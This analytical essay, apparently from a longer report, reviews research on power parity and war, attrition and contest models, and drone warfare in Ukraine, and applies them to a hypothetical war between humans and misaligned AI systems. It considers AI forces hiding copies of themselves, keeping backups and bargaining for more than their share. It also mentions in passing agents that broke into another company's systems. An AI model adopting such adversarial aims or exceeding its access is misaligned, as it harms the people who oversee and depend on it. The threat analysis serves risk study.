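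Most researchers measure countries' strength with an index from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of states and their wars. In *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, Williams explains that the index averages a country's shares of six world totals: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. A country with an average share of 6 percent counts as three times as strong as one with 2 percent, and two countries with similar scores count as evenly matched.

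Parity in these studies therefore means similar resources, not an even chance of winning, and for AI the two could differ greatly. If an AI side controlled all the world's military spending, steel and energy but had no soldiers or population, it would score 0.5, because it would have all of three of the six totals and none of the other three. Humans would also score 0.5, solely because of their soldiers and population.

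### How often equals fight

In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), Bremer compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. When he looked at power alone, roughly equal pairs were more likely to go to war. When he considered several conditions together, war was still more likely when neither side had an overwhelming advantage, but this condition ranked fifth of six in importance. Being neighbours mattered most, followed by having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy. The presence of a major power mattered least.

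Bremer's result suggests that very lopsided pairs of countries fought less. It does not show that exact equals fought most, because the other pairs can include countries that were clearly stronger than their rivals without having an overwhelming advantage.

The evidence is stronger for great powers. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, criticised earlier studies for mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear ones, and for overlooking geography and alliances. After correcting for these problems, he found "very strong evidence" that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. The pattern may have begun earlier, since great-power war between 1648 and 1815 was most likely when a challenger and its allies caught up with the dominant power.

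Moul's sample fits humans and AI better than Bremer's in one respect, because humans and misaligned AI systems would already have something to fight about. But there have never been many great powers, so his conclusion rests on few wars.

*Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) gives an explanation close to Blainey's. Reed combined a bargaining model with statistics on militarised conflict and concluded that states know least about each other's limits when they are nearly equal, which makes conflict more likely. Bas and Schub object that the balance of power is a poor indicator of uncertainty. They used their own measure and found that uncertainty makes states cautious. If near-equals do fight more often, uncertainty may not be the reason.

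Comparisons of equal and unequal pairs of countries need to account for size, because large countries have more interests to defend and more means of fighting for them, whoever their rival is. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that most studies don't do this properly. He found that unequal pairs seem less prone to conflict, but that an increase in one country's power still raises the risk. If one of two equals doubles its strength, the pair becomes less equal, which should make conflict less likely, but the added power raises the risk by more. An AI side that grew past parity might therefore become more likely to fight.

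*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler, 2017) reports the result that most undermines the whole debate. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters and develop at a similar pace, so neighbours often start out with similar strength and stay that way. Gibler found that controlling for any one of several indicators of the conditions in which states had emerged eliminated the statistical link between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no link between parity and war in that period. He credits a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states and coalitions.

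If Gibler is right, parity and conflict were correlated because both resulted from how neighbouring states formed. AI systems would have no such history, so the correlation would not help predict a conflict with them. His finding that relative strength changes little also means the historical record contains few shifts as fast as those people fear from AI.

Even researchers who find a link between power and conflict may find a tiny one. Williams used data from 1816 to 2014 on militarised confrontations, which include much more than wars. He first analysed which country in a pair starts a confrontation, and found that the stronger one was more likely to. He then analysed only whether a pair had a confrontation, and found that unevenly matched pairs had fewer. Williams presents these findings as contradictory, with the first supporting balance-of-power theory and the second power transition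 theory, and says he doesn't know why they differ.

Both can be true, though. If two equally strong countries each start five fights with each other in a thousand years, they fight ten times. If the stronger country in an unequal pair starts five fights and the weaker one starts one, they fight only six times, even though the stronger country starts most of those fights.

More importantly, the balance of power changed the predictions very little. By the estimates in his first analysis, a country ten times as strong as its rival has only about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a country facing an equal. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23, and the involvement of a major power multiplies them by about 3.

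In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow used his own data on wars since 1648 and found no support for power transition, balance-of-power or rationalist theories. He argued that rising and dominant states have fought mostly over their standing. AI systems might not care about standing. If so, they would lack the motive behind many past wars, and the record of those wars would reveal little about when AI systems would fight.

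### An index that can't pick winners

All the studies that rely on the index share a more basic problem. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the usual ratio of capabilities predicts who wins militarised disputes barely better than random guessing.

Many pairs in the earlier studies were therefore probably not evenly matched in the sense that matters for the bargaining model, which is their chance of winning. Two countries could have the same share of the world's steel and soldiers even though one would almost certainly win, and a country with a small share could have an even chance. A finding that "equals" fight more often therefore applies only to countries with similar resources.

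Random errors in an index of parity usually make a real relationship look weaker rather than create a false one, so the true effect of parity could be larger than the published estimates. But the errors may not be random, and if the index mostly picks out neighbours of similar age and size, correcting it could make the effect disappear.

Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. They trained a model on past disputes to estimate how the index's components relate to victory and defeat, instead of weighting the components equally. They then repeated an earlier study of power and benefits. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, they found that conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits had a preponderance of power.

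This agrees with Powell's argument that a mismatch between power and benefits makes war more likely, and it counts against the idea that the risk peaks at parity. If the same pattern held for AI systems that owned almost nothing, the likelihood of war would keep rising after they became as powerful as humans. It would fall only if people conceded enough to bring the AI systems' benefits into line with their power.

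Researchers disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. Williams thinks it seldom changes results much because the available measures are strongly correlated, but it changed the conclusion in Carroll and Kenkel's repeated study. *Deficiency of Disparity* points out that both the index and gross domestic product leave out readiness and the ability to project power, and implicitly assume that a country puts its whole economy into the war. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that quantitative rankings can give false confidence. A ranking of AI systems against armies would probably deserve even less trust, since there have been no wars between them on which to train a better measure.

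### How long even wars last

The evidence on duration is more consistent. *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) found that wars lasted longer when the two sides' capabilities were closer, although strategy and terrain also had large effects. *How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev, 2004) likewise found that wars between sides with similar observable capabilities lasted longer. It also found that states that start wars tend to get worse terms the longer the war lasts.

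These studies also depend on measures of material strength, but the problem is less serious here because resources can determine how long a country is able to keep fighting even when they don't determine who wins.

Fighting also takes longer to settle a disagreement when the sides are closely matched. Fey quotes Werner and Yuen's argument that consistent battlefield results bring the two sides' expectations together. When the sides are nearly equal, each wins some of the battles, so the results are inconsistent.

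Two sides that start with no idea which is stronger, and learn only from who wins each battle, take longer to find out when they are closely matched. If the stronger side wins 90 percent of battles, both sides need an average of two or three battles to be 95 percent sure which it is. If it wins 55 percent, they need an average of about 136. But if the war goes to the first side to get 15 battles ahead, a side that wins 55 percent of battles still has about a 95 percent chance of winning the war. A war could therefore look even to both sides for more than a hundred battles, although one of them was very likely to lose.

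Unequal wars can be long as well. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, lists several wars in which the stronger state had at least three times the capabilities of the weaker, and in one case 77 times. They include the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939 and the war between the United States and Japan, which lasted from 1941 to 1945. (Russia had about five times Ukraine's capabilities when its 2022 invasion stalled.)

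Debs explains such wars with a model in which two countries bargain twice. If they fight in the first round, the war is more likely to be decisive when they are very unequal. A strong country is tempted to demand so much that its opponent may fight, because a decisive victory now would remove the need for concessions later.

In an unequal war, each side can rationally believe it has a way to win. The strong country hopes its opponent will collapse in the first battle, while the weak country hopes to survive that battle and then find that the strong one lacks the resolve to go on. If the weak country does survive, the war can be long. A much weaker AI side that had hidden copies of itself in many places might have similar hopes, and humans might underestimate its chance of surviving.

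There is less evidence on whether wars between evenly matched sides are more destructive. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman studied the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, but more likely when alliances formed two opposing camps. Two dominant states needn't be equal, so this isn't a direct test of parity, but it does suggest that a world with two main powers can have more wars without having larger ones, or larger wars without having more of them. According to Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, great-power wars also became steadily rarer over their long history as wars became more severe.

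### Why numbers matter more than they seem to

The case that even wars cost more therefore rests largely on mathematical models. The oldest is the work of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed it in the 1910s for armies whose soldiers can all fire at each other. Each soldier disables a certain number of opponents a day, so an army's losses depend on how many opponents remain. If the loss rate is 0.1 and the armies are equally good, then each day

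losses of army A = 0.1 × size of army B

losses of army B = 0.1 × size of army A

The larger army loses fewer soldiers from the start, and its advantage grows as its opponent shrinks. The difference between the squares of the two sizes never changes, which is why the model is called the square law. When the smaller army is gone, the larger has the square root of that difference left. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500, about 866 of the 1,000 survive.

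| Size of the smaller army (against 1,000) | Days until the smaller army is gone | Losses on both sides | Share of all soldiers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 105 | 10% |
| 500 | 5.5 | 634 | 42% |
| 900 | 14.7 | 1,464 | 77% |
| 990 | 26.5 | 1,849 | 93% |

The duration in days is 10 × artanh(smaller army ÷ larger army), where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The duration grows without limit as the armies approach equal size. Two armies of exactly 1,000 would each be down to about 100 after 23 days and would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

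Real armies usually give up long before they are destroyed. If each army quits after losing 30 percent of its soldiers, a fight between 1,000 and 500 soldiers lasts about 1.6 days, and the two sides together lose 14 percent of their soldiers. A fight between equal armies lasts about 3.6 days, and they lose 30 percent. The even fight is still about twice as long, with about twice the share of soldiers lost, but neither figure jumps sharply at exact equality.

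Numbers matter more than quality under the square law. An army half the size of its opponent needs soldiers four times as deadly to make the fight even. A small number of very capable machines could therefore lose to a large number of mediocre ones.

However, this describes only one kind of fighting, and it may not describe even that. A Dupuy Institute blog post cites the military scholar Stephen Biddle's point that no one has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory. The model is more useful for explaining how small advantages can compound than for forecasting casualties.

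### Contests for a prize

In Lanchester's model, the armies keep fighting regardless of their losses. Economists instead ask how much effort the prize is worth. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Neither side recovers its effort, even if it wins.

If effort costs both sides the same, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, and together they use up half of it. If effort costs one side four times as much, the cheaper side makes four times the effort and has an 80 percent chance of winning, but each side spends only 16 percent of the prize's value, or 32 percent in total. For any chance p that the stronger side has of winning, the total is

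spending by both sides = 2 × p × (1 − p) × value of the prize

| Cost of effort to the weaker side, relative to the stronger | Stronger side's chance of winning | Spending by both sides | Expected gain of the stronger side | Expected gain of the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 9 | 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

(Spending and gains are percentages of the prize's value.)

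Evenly matched contests waste the most effort, because extra effort changes the odds most when they are close. A side that is far behind gains little from trying harder, so it tries less, and its opponent can then do the same. But as the sides become less equal, the weaker side's expected gain falls much faster than the waste does. An unequal contest is therefore worse for humans if they are the weaker side: in the last row, they could expect to end up with 1 percent of the prize, compared with 25 percent at parity.

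How much evenly matched sides waste also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. If the chance of winning depended on each side's effort squared, so that twice the effort gave four-to-one odds, two equal sides would together spend effort worth as much as the prize.

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a model called the war of attrition to explain disputes between animals. Both rivals' losses grow until one quits, and the other takes the prize. If a rival could predict exactly when its opponent would quit, it would either stay slightly longer or leave at once. Two identical rivals can therefore be in equilibrium only if neither can predict when the other will quit.

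Suppose the prize is worth 100 days of fighting to each side. In equilibrium, each side has about a 1 percent chance of quitting on any given day, and the contest lasts 50 days on average. Together the two sides spend, on average, exactly what the prize is worth. About one contest in seven lasts more than 100 days, and in those even the winner spends more than it gains. Neither side makes a mistake by fighting on, because it cannot recover what it has already spent and only decides each day whether one more day is worth it.

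A war of attrition between unequal rivals can end immediately, because if both know that one side can hold out much longer, the other has no reason to begin. As in the Tullock contest, the waste comes from the rivals being closely matched, but here they must be matched in their willingness to suffer rather than their ability to inflict harm.

### Fights between animals

Researchers can study many more fights between animals than wars between states, and they can choose which animals fight. In *A Test of the Sequential Assessment Game*, Enquist and colleagues (1990) staged fights between males of a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*. The fish usually begin with displays and move on to more dangerous behaviour, such as biting and mouth wrestling. Fights lasted longer when the two fish were closer in weight. Studies of many other species have found the same pattern.

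One explanation is that each animal compares its own strength with its opponent's, and a small difference takes longer to notice. Similarly, the two armies need 136 battles to discover which is stronger.

But Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The Mismeasure of Animal Contests*, showed that the pattern can appear even if animals learn nothing about their opponents. Each animal might simply fight until it reaches its own limit. In a very unequal pair, the smaller animal is usually small for its species and gives up early, so the fight is short. Two large animals of similar size can both fight for a long time. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to measure each animal's size as well as the difference in size between them.

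If wars are long because the sides can't tell who is stronger, a clear advantage should shorten a war between humans and AI. But if each side fights until it can endure no more, a weak AI side with great endurance could fight for years against a much stronger human side.

### What changes when one side is software

Lanchester's basic equations do not include reinforcements. An AI side could copy its software almost instantly, but each copy would need a chip to run on and machines to act in the physical world. Humans take about twenty years to raise and train a new soldier.

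Even slow replacement of losses can end a fight between equal forces. Two armies of 1,000 with the same loss rate of 0.1 would fight without end if neither replaced its losses. If the AI side adds 10 machines a day, or 1 percent of its original force, the fight ends in 17 days with no human soldiers left and about 450 machines still running. Humans would have to start with 1,100 soldiers to make the fight even again. Comparing forces only on the first day would therefore be misleading if one side could replace its losses faster.

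An even war can become far more destructive if both sides fight with machines they can replace. With 1,000 machines against 990 and no replacements, the fight lasts about 26 days and destroys 1,849 machines. If each side adds 100 a day, it lasts 53 days and destroys about 10,600. How much that matters depends on whether only machines are destroyed. The factories and power stations that supply them would be obvious targets, and people also depend on these facilities.

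Copying could also make an even war very short, because parity leads to long, costly fights only when victory takes many separate successes. Lanchester assumed that soldiers die one at a time, but identical copies of an AI system may all have the same flaw, so humans who found a way to disable one copy might be able to disable every copy at once. An AI side might likewise find a flaw in software that many human armies use. If each side had an equal chance of finding such a flaw first, the odds of winning would be even, but the war might last only a few hours.

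The two sides would probably also differ in their willingness to bear losses. An AI system with secure backups might not mind losing most of its running copies, while humans can't restore the dead. But a system that cared only about finishing some task might give up easily once fighting stopped helping it do so, and people wouldn't know which kind of system they faced.

Not knowing how much the other side minds fighting is less dangerous than not knowing its strength. If both sides know the odds of winning, dividing the disputed good in proportion to those odds is still better than war, however little either side minds fighting. If they don't know the odds, Baliga and Sjöström explain, there may be no division that every possible opponent would accept. Even when the odds are known, an AI side that would hardly suffer in a war could demand a larger share than its chance of winning. If the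 odds are even, and war would do humans harm equal to losing 0.3 of the good but do the AI side no harm, any division that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.8 is better than war for at least one side and worse for neither. Humans could then be left with as little as 0.2, despite having an even chance of winning.

Such an AI side would also probably win an endurance contest, unless humans had some advantage to offset its patience. For example, they might be able to cut off its electricity, which would limit how long it could hold out, however much it was willing to suffer.

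An AI side would also have no population comparable to the human one. Researchers usually measure the severity of a war in battle deaths, which both sides suffer in wars between states but only humans would suffer in a war with AI. If both sides lost the same share of their fighting strength, millions of people could die while the AI side lost only hardware. Hungry or frightened citizens may also press their governments to make peace. An AI side would have no civilians to do this, so prolonged fighting might put much more pressure to settle on humans than on their opponent.

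## Whether autonomous weapons produce stalemate

A war between evenly matched forces could also drag on because the weapons make attacking cause more losses than either side will accept. The main evidence is from Ukraine, where both armies rely heavily on drones and neither has found a way to win with acceptable losses. Few of these drones are autonomous weapons, though. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, noted that humans piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones, and most of the machines in reports from 2026 still have human operators. The war is therefore better evidence about cheap drones and constant surveillance than about weapons that select their own targets.

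### Why the front barely moves

According to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), the front line is more than 1,100 km long and has moved only slightly since late 2022. A "kill zone" roughly 16 to 32 km wide lies on either side of it, where drones, mines and artillery threaten anyone who moves. Drone crews also use thermal cameras to find people at night. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group would need four hours to walk a kilometre because its members had to hide each time they heard a drone.

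At that pace, it takes 64 hours to walk 16 km. If drones hit 2 percent of the soldiers still moving each hour, a rate invented for illustration, about 27 percent would make it across 16 km, but fewer than 8 percent would make it across 32 km. The depth of the zone therefore matters a great deal. One Ukrainian commander says the zone grows wider every day, according to *ذا أتلانتيك*, Shorouk News' summary of a report in *The Atlantic*.

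Gathering troops is as dangerous as moving them. Attackers usually try to break through by assembling more soldiers at one point than the defenders have there. Rob Lee, who monitors the war for an American think tank, told NPR that it is now virtually impossible for either side to do this without the other detecting the force and firing on it. Drone crews spread over many kilometres can all strike the assembled force without moving. Tanks and armoured carriers are even easier to spot than soldiers.

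Defending takes few soldiers by comparison. In many places Ukraine has fewer than about six per kilometre, hidden underground in groups of two to four. Their main job is to report Russian movements to the drone crews behind them. Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, says the country will make 10 million drones in 2026, enough for about 24 a day per kilometre of front. NPR expects Russia to make more than 7 million.

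Lee and other analysts attribute 80 percent of all casualties to drones. This doesn't mean casualties would have been 80 percent lower without drones, because artillery and mines would have hit some of the same soldiers.

Russia took hundreds of square kilometres a month in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025. Since May 2026 it has gained an average of about 10.5 square kilometres a month, according to an AFP analysis in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*.

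Fighting was heavy despite the small net change in territory. OBOZ.UA's *У листопаді армія Путіна зазнала рекордних втрат* (2026) cites November estimates from the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that maps the front. Russian troops established a presence on about 232 square kilometres, while Ukrainian troops liberated or cleared about 214. Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in a high count, says that 68,104 Russian soldiers died or were seriously wounded. OBOZ.UA divides these losses by Russia's net gain to get about 3,424 per square kilometre, but dividing them by the roughly 197 square kilometres that Russian troops seized or consolidated gives about 350.

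"Stalemate" may already be a slightly outdated description of the war in Ukraine. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) cites ISW's 1 November assessment that Russia had lost the initiative across the theatre as a whole. Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026) reports Zelenskyy's statement that Ukrainian troops have retaken 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements around Oleksandrivka since January. Ukraine's Third Army Corps claims to have retaken another 277 square kilometres near Lyman in Operation Vivaldi.

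However, retaking ground in a nearly empty zone can mean removing only a few people. Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026) reports that the Russians in the first 85 square kilometres retaken near Lyman had slipped behind Ukrainian positions in groups of one or two.

### How the two sides copy and counter each other

CNAS thought drones had not given Russia or Ukraine a decisive edge partly because each copied the other so quickly. Russia soon adopted the homemade exploding drones Ukraine was using, since anyone can buy many of the parts. Ukraine found it harder to match Russia's purpose-built military drones and never fully closed the gap.

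There is no good measure of how long copying takes, but the use of ground robots suggests that it depends on what the other side has to copy. Focus notes that Russia used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that Ukraine's army carried out 2,900 front-line missions with ground robots in November 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the monthly total, including supply runs and evacuations, had passed 25,000 by August. Yet in November Focus reported no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of armed ground robots. Russia had the machines early but hadn't matched the way Ukraine was starting to use them.

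Many countermeasures are simple. Russian soldiers have hung nets over windows to keep exploding drones out of buildings. Soldiers also travel through disused gas pipes, some barely wide enough to crawl through, to get past the kill zone. In November Russia used autumn weather more often to drive armoured vehicles deep into the zone before the infantry got out, but ISW found that this did not lead to larger gains. Russia has had more success with jet-powered drones, which often evade Ukraine's air defences.

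### Attacks by machines alone

Ukraine has started to attack some positions without infantry. Its best-documented success was in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025. Deccan Herald describes a video in which small remote-controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kg of explosives, approach a Russian trench. An aerial drone drops a bomb, one vehicle drives up and explodes, and a cardboard sign offering surrender appears above the trench. Two Russian soldiers then walk to the Ukrainian lines. Mykola Zinkevych, the officer who commanded the attack, said Ukraine had lost soldiers trying to storm the same trench.

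In April 2026, Zelenskyy said that unmanned systems had taken an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war. Deccan Herald linked his claim to the Kharkiv attack, but Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials had not named the place and that the claim could not be independently verified.

Robots can take a trench more easily than they can hold one. Most last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, so soldiers have to follow to hold the ground, or at least to change the batteries.

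A Ukrainian attack in Kupiansk in February 2026 destroyed a Russian position instead of taking it, according to Andrii Kopach, the lieutenant who planned the attack. By his account, Russian troops were storing ammunition in a school and had put nets over its windows. Ukrainian operators in a distant city sent ground robots through a snowstorm, which gave some protection from Russian drones. One robot fired rockets at the windows, and two others exploded in or near the building and set off the ammunition. Kopach says the school collapsed with at least nine Russian soldiers inside.

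The boldest claim about autonomy comes from Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps says it used heavy drones to drop ground robots behind Russian lines (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*). Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* adds that the robots landed more than 10 km behind the lines and then drove themselves to assigned targets. Even if this is true, the robots were self-driving bombs rather than autonomous weapons, because people had already chosen the targets.

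The largest reported robot attack involved 28 Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman in late October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to Russian military bloggers, who say that 18 of the robots carried anti-tank launchers, two automatic grenade launchers and eight explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and stopped them with drones. Channel 24 describes the robots as remotely controlled. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether infantry or aerial drones had taken part.

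Russian sources also say the robots had no air cover, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*. If so, the failure may have had less to do with the robots than with how Ukraine used them.

### Drones or tactics

The kill zone in Ukraine suggests that small drones favour forces that stay hidden over those that move. Before 2022, people who believed in a "drone revolution" mostly expected nearly the opposite, that drones would help attackers. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) summarises the believers' argument that drones would slip past air defences, give poor states a cheap air force and let armies fight from a distance without sending in ground troops.

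Drones can't have started the stalemate in Ukraine, because the front had already settled by the end of 2022. A former Ukrainian sergeant told NPR that when he joined the army that year, nobody had trained drone operators, and units asked drivers to try. Drones may have hardened the stalemate later, given the casualty figures and how much the front slowed as drone production grew.

Calcara and colleagues base their alternative on Biddle's argument that firepower has made it deadly to be exposed on a battlefield since about the First World War. Armies can still advance if they use cover and concealment, spread out, suppress enemy fire, move in small independent units and combine different kinds of forces. Defenders need deep positions and reserves. On this view, the outcome depends less on who has the newest weapon than on who has mastered these methods, which are very hard to coordinate.

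Calcara and colleagues extend this to the air, where aircraft try to hide from air defences, which try to find them without revealing their own positions. They studied recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defence and jamming, needed skilled crews and expensive support, and didn't make close combat obsolete. Terrain also matters, because forests and cities offer far more places to hide than deserts.

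The study covers drones weighing more than 600 kg, and the war in Ukraine seems to support its findings for that class. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare estimated a 90 percent chance that Russian air defences would shoot down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone. But the drones that dominate the kill zone are much smaller and cheaper, so an army can lose thousands of them and keep fighting, which it can't do with Gray Eagles.

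The fighting near Lyman gives the sceptics some support. During Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps says it jammed Russian drones, shelled positions with robots and then blew the robots up inside the fortifications. It claims to have retaken a large area. Two weeks after the operation ended, 28 robots apparently attacked without air cover and failed. Both accounts are one-sided, but together they fit Biddle's argument that a weapon works best in combination with others. A Ukrainian officer quoted by Deccan Herald thinks results depend mainly on how well the commander, staff and operators are trained.

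However, drones have made Biddle's methods much harder to use. Thermal cameras make a lot of concealment ineffective, and an army that spreads its soldiers out in twos and threes struggles to gather enough of them to exploit a gap. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, sees this as part of a longer trend in which deadlier weapons push armies to disperse and make their operations harder to coordinate. Drones and tactics are therefore compatible explanations, because drones raise the skill an attack requires, and neither army in Ukraine has reliably reached that level.

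### When drones helped to win quickly

In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones extensively against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh and won in about six weeks. Some commentators called the drones a "magic bullet". The quick victory suggests that drones do not always favour the defender.

Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* attributes the differing effects of drones to the balance between the sides. In Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, drones worked well only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents, and they became less effective against advanced air defences. They also didn't win without troops on the ground. Drones can therefore speed up an unequal war but slow down one in which both sides can find and hit each other. Calcara and colleagues suggest that an outside power could restore the balance in a drone-heavy war by giving the losing side air defences,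 jamming equipment and trained people.

There are few good cases to generalise from. The academic article *The drone revolution?* criticises research on how well drones work in military campaigns for focusing mostly on American interventions. None of those interventions involved an army of machines that could keep fighting without human direction.

### What Ukraine reveals about a war with AI

In the war in Ukraine, cheap machines constantly watch and attack people, who adapt by digging in, spreading out, and waiting for bad weather or moving underground. Human forces can hold a line this way for years, though with terrible casualties. The machines still depend on people to repair them, change their batteries, choose most of their targets and occupy the ground they clear.

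But humans command both the Russian and Ukrainian armies, and both armies have drones. If Ukraine did lose 28 robots near Lyman, it lost no soldiers with them. An AI side willing to accept such losses could repeat the attack as long as its factories could replace the robots, so a kill zone that stopped human infantry might not stop the AI side.

On the other hand, an AI side might struggle to use what it won. It would have no infantry to relieve its robots, so it would need machines that could guard, repair and recharge each other. Jamming could also remain a problem. A ground robot in Ukraine is useless if it loses its link to the operator, and hills and vegetation make that link less reliable. Large AI models run in data centres, so a robot that depended on one would need a similar link. A smaller onboard model could work without a link, but would probably be less capable.

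A war between humans and AI systems might have no front line. Russia and Ukraine each have territory behind the kill zone where they can build drones, train soldiers and rest. Humans and AI systems would share cities and a power grid, so neither side would have such a refuge. A stalemate might then leave both sides unable to run a power station or a chip factory safely, which could harm civilians far more than a static front would.

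The prospect of a long stalemate could make war less likely because, as Mearsheimer argued, states tend to hold back when they expect a war of attrition. Lindsay describes the opposite effect. If machines do the fighting and both sides expect to lose less, the bargaining range shrinks, and smaller misjudgements of the odds are enough to rule out a deal. Lindsay doubts that wars with such small losses will happen, because drones on both sides have made attrition worse in Ukraine, but there is a danger that leaders or AI systems will expect them anyway.

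### How to tell the causes apart

Evidence from the war in Ukraine doesn't yet show whether drones cause stalemate or whether it comes from the two sides having similar resources, but the two explanations make different predictions.

| Change in the war | If equal resources cause the stalemate | If drones cause it |
|---|---|---|
| One side gets far more soldiers, ammunition and drones | The front moves | The front stays put |
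| Both sides lose most of their drones but stay evenly matched | The front stays put | The front moves |

The war in Ukraine is the closest test of the first row so far. Russia began the invasion much stronger on the usual index and still has far more troops, yet the front has hardly moved. This is evidence against equal resources as the cause of the stalemate. But foreign aid has made up part of the difference. Ukraine also expects to build more drones than Russia this year, so the two sides may be fairly even in the weapons that cause most of the casualties.

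Operation Vivaldi suggests that drones don't always produce stalemate. If the Third Army Corps advanced because it had jammed Russian drones while its own kept working, an advantage in drones can move the front. The stalemate would then depend on the two sides having similar drone forces, and a side that got far enough ahead could end it.

To isolate the effect of autonomy, we would have to compare piloted and autonomous drones in similar numbers, on similar ground and against similar troops. Heavy jamming could make this comparison possible, because it cuts a pilot's link to the drone but doesn't stop a drone that can find and attack targets by itself. If attackers could advance under jamming against piloted drones but not against autonomous ones, autonomy would be helping to stop them. If they did equally badly against both, cheap munitions, mines and artillery would be enough to explain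 the stalemate.

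## Whether machine decisions escalate a conflict

Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but people still decide when to attack and how far to go. If machines took over those decisions, a small clash might grow into a major war before anyone could stop it. Whether this would make evenly matched conflicts more dangerous depends on how machines escalate and whether they escalate more when the sides are close in strength.

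### How machines could escalate a conflict

The most familiar fear is that machines will act before people can check their decisions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and reported a malfunction instead of an attack (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

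Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31 percent. If someone on duty catches nine false alarms in ten, the chance that one gets through falls to about 4 percent. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine instead of looking for its mistakes, weakens this protection, and it disappears if nobody has time to think. But speed can also help, since a system that detects a launch sooner gives leaders longer to decide what to do.

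Automated systems can also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other, even if each follows its instructions perfectly. Suppose each side's system answers any attack with one that is 10 percent stronger. After 25 responses, the attacks are more than ten times as strong as the first. If people approved one response a day, this would take 25 days, and someone would probably object during that time. Systems that responded once a second would reach the same level in 25 seconds.

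The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large automated sale of futures contracts helped set off a crash in American share prices that no trader had wanted, as high-speed trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to each other. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day, and much of the fall had happened within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

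In some ways the analogy makes war look too safe. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can pause both sides of a war or cancel a missile strike. A low share price also attracts buyers, while an attack gives its victim a reason to retaliate. In other ways the analogy exaggerates the danger, because aircraft take time to reach their targets and armies run out of missiles. It fits cyberattacks best, because they can be almost as fast as trades. They can also go undetected for longer, as when OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

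Machines might also misunderstand what an opponent means. A state may spare an obvious target to show that it wants a limited fight, and a machine may miss the gesture or treat it as weakness. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. People could misread machines too. If an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake, the other side may not believe its owner's claim that it was an accident, because a deliberate attacker might say the same.

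Losing machines also does leaders less political harm than losing people. As Lindsay argued, when both sides lose less by fighting, there are fewer deals that both prefer to war. But losing machines instead of people might calm a crisis, because a destroyed drone leaves no grieving families to demand revenge.

### Wargames with human players

Some experimental evidence supports the calming effect. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which teams of national-security professionals responded after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Teams that lost a drone responded with more restraint than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American drone, Donald Trump called off an air strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

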